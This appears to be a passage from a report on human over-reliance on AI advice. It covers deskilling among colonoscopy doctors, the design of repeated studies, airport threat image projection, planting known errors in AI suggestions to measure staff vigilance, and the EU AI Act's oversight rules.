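Using AI for a long time may also make people worse at doing a task without it. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this long-term dependence from over-reliance, which concerns single decisions, but note that the two can reinforce each other. Someone who can no longer find the right answer alone is less likely to notice when the AI's answer is wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers examined only procedures performed without the AI. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The rate fell by 6 percentage points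 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the link with AI remained after statistical adjustment.

Whether the doctors had lost skill is disputed. The study compared two periods, so differences in patients or season, or a decline that had already begun, could explain some or all of the fall. It had no comparison group of centres that never received the AI. A stronger design would introduce the AI at different centres on randomly chosen dates and keep measuring unaided procedures at all of them for a year or more.

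Even if the AI was responsible, doctors may have kept their skill but stopped using all of it. They could have got used to waiting for a prompt, or the clinics could have changed how they organised the work. Lost skill would take practice to rebuild, but a reminder might be enough to restore attention. A hospital could test this by telling a random half of its doctors, just before an unaided procedure, to expect no prompts.

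The possible loss of skill must also be weighed against the benefit of the AI. In one randomised trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas from 40.4% to 54.8%, and in another from 20.3% to 29.1%. A doctor who always has AI might therefore find more adenomas than before, despite losing some skill. The loss would matter when the AI was unavailable or missed an adenoma.

### Designing a repeated measure

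Repeated studies of over-reliance should directly measure how often people accept advice when it is wrong, and keep other conditions as constant as possible. Testing the same people in every round prevents a change in who takes part from being mistaken for a change in behaviour. The apparent fall in belief that ChatGPT is conscious, for instance, came from separate samples of people, which may have differed.

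Participants who return for later rounds will learn how the test works and may start to hunt for errors, so each round also needs some newcomers. If the newcomers accept more wrong advice than the returning participants, practice or selective drop-out is probably affecting the results.

The questions should also stay equally difficult. People have less basis for rejecting a wrong answer to a hard question, so harder questions could raise acceptance on their own. In each round, a random part of the panel should answer without AI. Their answers would show whether the difficulty had changed and how often people gave the AI's wrong answer by coincidence.

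The advice should contain planted errors at a fixed rate, because a live model's error rate would probably fall over the years, which could itself make people less watchful. If 500 people each answered 40 questions, four of them with wrong advice, their 2,000 responses to wrong advice would be enough to estimate the acceptance rate to within 2 or 3 percentage points.

A fixed error rate of 10% will resemble ordinary use less and less as models improve. Researchers could also test another group at a current model's error rate, but this requires a much larger sample when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1%, the same 500 people would see only 200 wrong suggestions in total, and the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points.

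Results also need to be reported separately for each model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found that improvement depended on the provider. Different models also attract different users, as Sharma and colleagues point out, so an overall average could change whenever people switched products. Randomly assigning models to panel members would avoid this. Using the same recorded answers in every round would show whether people's responses to the same advice change over time.

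Some questions will have to go as models improve. Newer models already answer most of the film questions correctly, so wrong answers to them no longer resemble the advice people get from a current chatbot. But the questions that newer models still get wrong may be harder for people too. To keep the series comparable, researchers can use the old and new questions together for one round, as in this invented example:

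| Round | Acceptance given error, old questions | Acceptance given error, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | Not used |
| 2028 | 42% | 50% |
| 2029 | Not used | 53% |

Measured acceptance rose by 13 points between the first and last rounds. The 2028 round shows that the new questions account for 8 of those points, so acceptance itself rose by about 5. This assumes that the gap between the two sets of questions stays the same from year to year, which a second round of overlap would test.

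To estimate the total number of accepted errors, researchers would still need the number of uses and the error rate in ordinary use. Companies that run chatbots could supply the number of uses, and regular audits of a sample of answers could supply the error rate. Multiplying these by the rate at which panel members accept wrong advice would give an estimate that does not depend on anyone noticing the errors, if people accept wrong advice at work about as often as they do in the panel.

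## Planting known errors in live work

A panel shows how people treat wrong advice in a test. An employer could plant known errors in live work to find out how staff treat it in their jobs. Airports already do something similar with screeners, the security officers who check X-ray images of baggage.

### Fictional weapons in real bags

Threat image projection (TIP) is software that adds fictional weapons and bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works for cabin baggage:

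1. The screener logs in with a personal ID and checks the image of each bag.
2. In a small share of images, usually 1% to 4%, the software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a prohibited item at a random position.
3. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item was fictional.
4. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. If it was not, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.

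A screener who does not respond within a set time sees a message saying that they missed a fictional item (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

The software records whether the screener finds each fictional item, and the share found is the screener's hit rate. At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate is too low must take extra training and pass a test before returning to work. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. As adopted, the European Union's *EC Regulation 2015/1998* (2015) allowed TIP to replace classroom or computer-based refresher training if the system had at least 6,000 images. It also allowed the results to count towards a screener's recertification.

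### How well the scores match other tests

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a rough comparison of groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the individual.

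| Reliability | Fictional items needed per screener, first half-year | Fictional items needed per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

In the last half-year, 82% of screeners saw too few fictional items for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. The number needed had risen because most screeners were finding nearly all the items, so their scores differed little and did little to distinguish careful staff from careless ones. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have got to know the stored pictures. Hofer and Schwaninger had met the same problem with cabin baggage, while a harder set of images for hold baggage gave reliable scores.

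The researchers then compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 tests. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had about 46% higher odds of finding it, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. TIP scores therefore predict, to some extent, how well screeners find real items. However, screeners found fictional items more often than real ones, so a TIP score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons. Buser and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP scores and covert tests in one set of data and none in another.

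Short tests taken away from the checkpoint can predict screeners' performance too. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) gave American screeners 72 simulated bag images on a tablet. Those who did better were also faster and more accurate at work. CASRA (2012), a Swiss organisation that offers an X-ray test for job candidates, reported that people who scored higher on the test found more TIP items.

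These results are encouraging for laboratory tests in general, but they concern skill at finding objects. The X-ray machines in the study by Buser and colleagues did not detect explosives automatically, so screeners had no machine advice to accept or reject.

Another weakness of the hit rate is that a screener can increase it by raising the alarm more often. Hofer and Schwaninger found that the share of ordinary bags on which screeners raised an alarm ranged from 0% to 19%. An employer who planted errors in AI advice would face the same problem, so they would also need to record how often staff reject good suggestions.

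### Planting wrong AI advice

The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) presents TIP as a way to keep people alert when they oversee automated decisions. None of the studies at Penda, Alibaba or the German and Swedish screening programmes planted wrong AI suggestions in live work. The closest case is the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where a software fault produced wrong scores.

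Suppose an insurer has an AI that recommends paying or refusing claims. To plant an error, the insurer first needs to know the right answer. It could have two experienced assessors decide a sample of claims independently, then select those on which both agreed with the AI. On some of these, the software would replace the AI's recommendation with a mistake that the AI had made on a similar claim. The rest would keep the correct recommendation, so that the insurer could see whether staff can tell good advice from bad.

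The software must then stop the error before it does harm. When an employee makes a decision on one of the altered claims, the software would hold back that decision and reveal the planted error. The assessors' decision would then go to the customer. If the software failed, the claim should stay on hold.

Planting errors only works if there is a gap between the decision and its effect. An insurer can delay a letter by a minute, but a customer service agent can't take back a message the customer has already read. At Penda, clinicians were uncomfortable withdrawing a plan they had already explained, so a clinic would need to reveal a planted error before the clinician discussed it with the patient.

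A safer version inserts a complete old case with a known outcome into the queue, so no current patient or client depends on the answer. Some hold-baggage systems do this with prepared images of whole bags, both harmless and dangerous, which works because the screeners never see the passengers. Evans and colleagues similarly slipped old mammograms into a hospital's normal work, though without AI advice. The method doesn't suit jobs in which staff meet the person concerned.

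Staff must also be unable to tell which errors were planted. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images where the software had placed the item among loose belongings in a tray, but in only 8% of those where it had placed the item in a bag.

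Staff could spot an AI plant if its explanation contradicted its recommendation or used an unusual style. To avoid this, the insurer could have the same AI write an explanation for the wrong recommendation, then ask an assessor to check that it was plausible. The insurer would also need to replace plants regularly, because colleagues will discuss them. For some TIP systems in Britain, the regulator requires 10% of the images to be changed before it will re-approve a set, according to the CAA's *Threat Image Projection*.

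### How many planted errors are enough

The margin of error depends on the acceptance rate *p* and the number of planted errors *n*:

*95% margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

If staff accept 30% of the planted errors, the formula gives these results:

| Planted errors | Margin on the acceptance rate | Gap needed to tell two such rates apart |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 points | 25 points |
| 100 | 9 points | 13 points |
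| 500 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 2,000 | 2 points | 3 points |

Even with 100 planted errors each, an employee who accepts 30% of them and one who accepts 40% could be equally careful. With 25 each, the scores are almost useless for ranking people. If 40 employees all had a true acceptance rate of 30%, their scores would typically range from about 10% to 50% by chance alone. A manager who sent the worst five for retraining would be picking them by chance, and most would improve afterwards even if the training did nothing.

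The airport data point the same way. Buser and colleagues found that a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, accurately described how reliability changed with the number of fictional items:

*new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Here *r* is the original reliability and *k* is the new number of items divided by the old one. If 100 items give a reliability of 0.7, 25 items give only 0.37, so nearly two-thirds of the variation in scores would be due to chance.

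Teams are easier to compare than individuals. If 20 people each receive 25 planted errors, their 500 responses are enough to detect a difference of about 6 percentage points between two teams or two years, so a fall from 30% to 25% could still be chance. For comparisons between years, the planted errors must also be equally difficult.

Collecting enough responses takes time. An employee who receives 50 AI suggestions a day, 2% of them planted, will see 100 planted errors in 100 working days, or about five months. Airport screeners see so many bags that they met 345 fictional items in an average half-year. Scoring someone who handles five complicated cases a day would take years.

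### Objections and replies

A planted error could reach a patient or client if the safeguard failed. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered it unethical to deliberately show hotline workers wrong scores. Holding the decision before it takes effect reduces the risk of an error getting through, and using old cases nearly removes it, but both take staff time away from real cases. If an error could be fatal and nothing can reliably stop it, an employer should use only old cases.

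Consent is easier to obtain from staff than from clients. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues knew that TIP monitored their performance, but not which bags contained fictional items. An employer could give staff the same general notice. But clients have not agreed to have false advice put in their files, which is another reason to use old cases with the names removed.

Staff may also feel that their employer is trying to trap them. In Almog's study, freelancers turned down good advice when an evaluator could see how much they relied on AI, and employees who fear punishment for accepting a planted error may do the same. Reporting results only for teams would reduce this pressure and avoid individual scores that are too imprecise to justify a penalty.

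Staff might start to hunt for plants. If this leads them to look for real mistakes, it is a benefit, but the score no longer measures how they would behave without the plants. If they look for signs of a plant, such as odd wording, their scores will improve while real errors still get through. Reviewers could test for this by checking whether staff also catch more of the AI's real errors. Feedback about plants could also mislead staff. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no fictional item. A message that a suggestion was "not a plant" could similarly reassure an employee about a real AI error.

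Planting also makes errors more common, and people find rare targets harder to spot. The size of this effect depends on how often the AI is already wrong. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, planting errors in another 1% raises the total by half. If it is wrong in one case in 1,000, planting at the same rate makes errors 11 times as common, and people would then probably accept a smaller share of them than they would in a workplace without planted errors. Airports accept this because they want to make screeners more alert, and an employer who planned to keep planting errors permanently could make the same argument. An employer who wanted to measure ordinary behaviour would have to plant fewer errors and wait longer for a result.

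### Milder alternatives

Employers can run some tests without planting errors in live work. In the editorial quoted by Hall, Clauser proposes that each hospital regularly test its mammography AI on a separate set of cases that represents its patients. This measures how often the AI is wrong, but not how often radiologists accept its mistakes. The hospital could measure that by asking its radiologists to read the same set with the AI's advice, though the laboratory effect might distort the results.

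Another option is to review logged disagreements between staff and the AI. A reviewer who doesn't know which answer came from the AI can judge which was better, and so find good suggestions that staff rejected. But most accepted errors appear in the log as agreements, so the reviewer must also check a random sample of those. Agreements can make up nearly all decisions. TechDispatch cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases.

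Reviewing past decisions is safe but slow. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer would have to check about 5,000 decisions to find 100 wrong suggestions, whereas an employer can plant 100. TechDispatch adds that a review of past decisions may find an error only after it has done harm.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will soon require providers of high-risk AI systems to address over-reliance, but not to measure it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to override the system and to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias. The article specifies no test for automation bias and no maximum rate of accepted errors.

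Making people aware of over-reliance is a weak substitute for measuring their behaviour. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on AI, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that its focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, including the context in which people use a system. Employers control much of that context, such as how long staff have for each case.

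The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to AI for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
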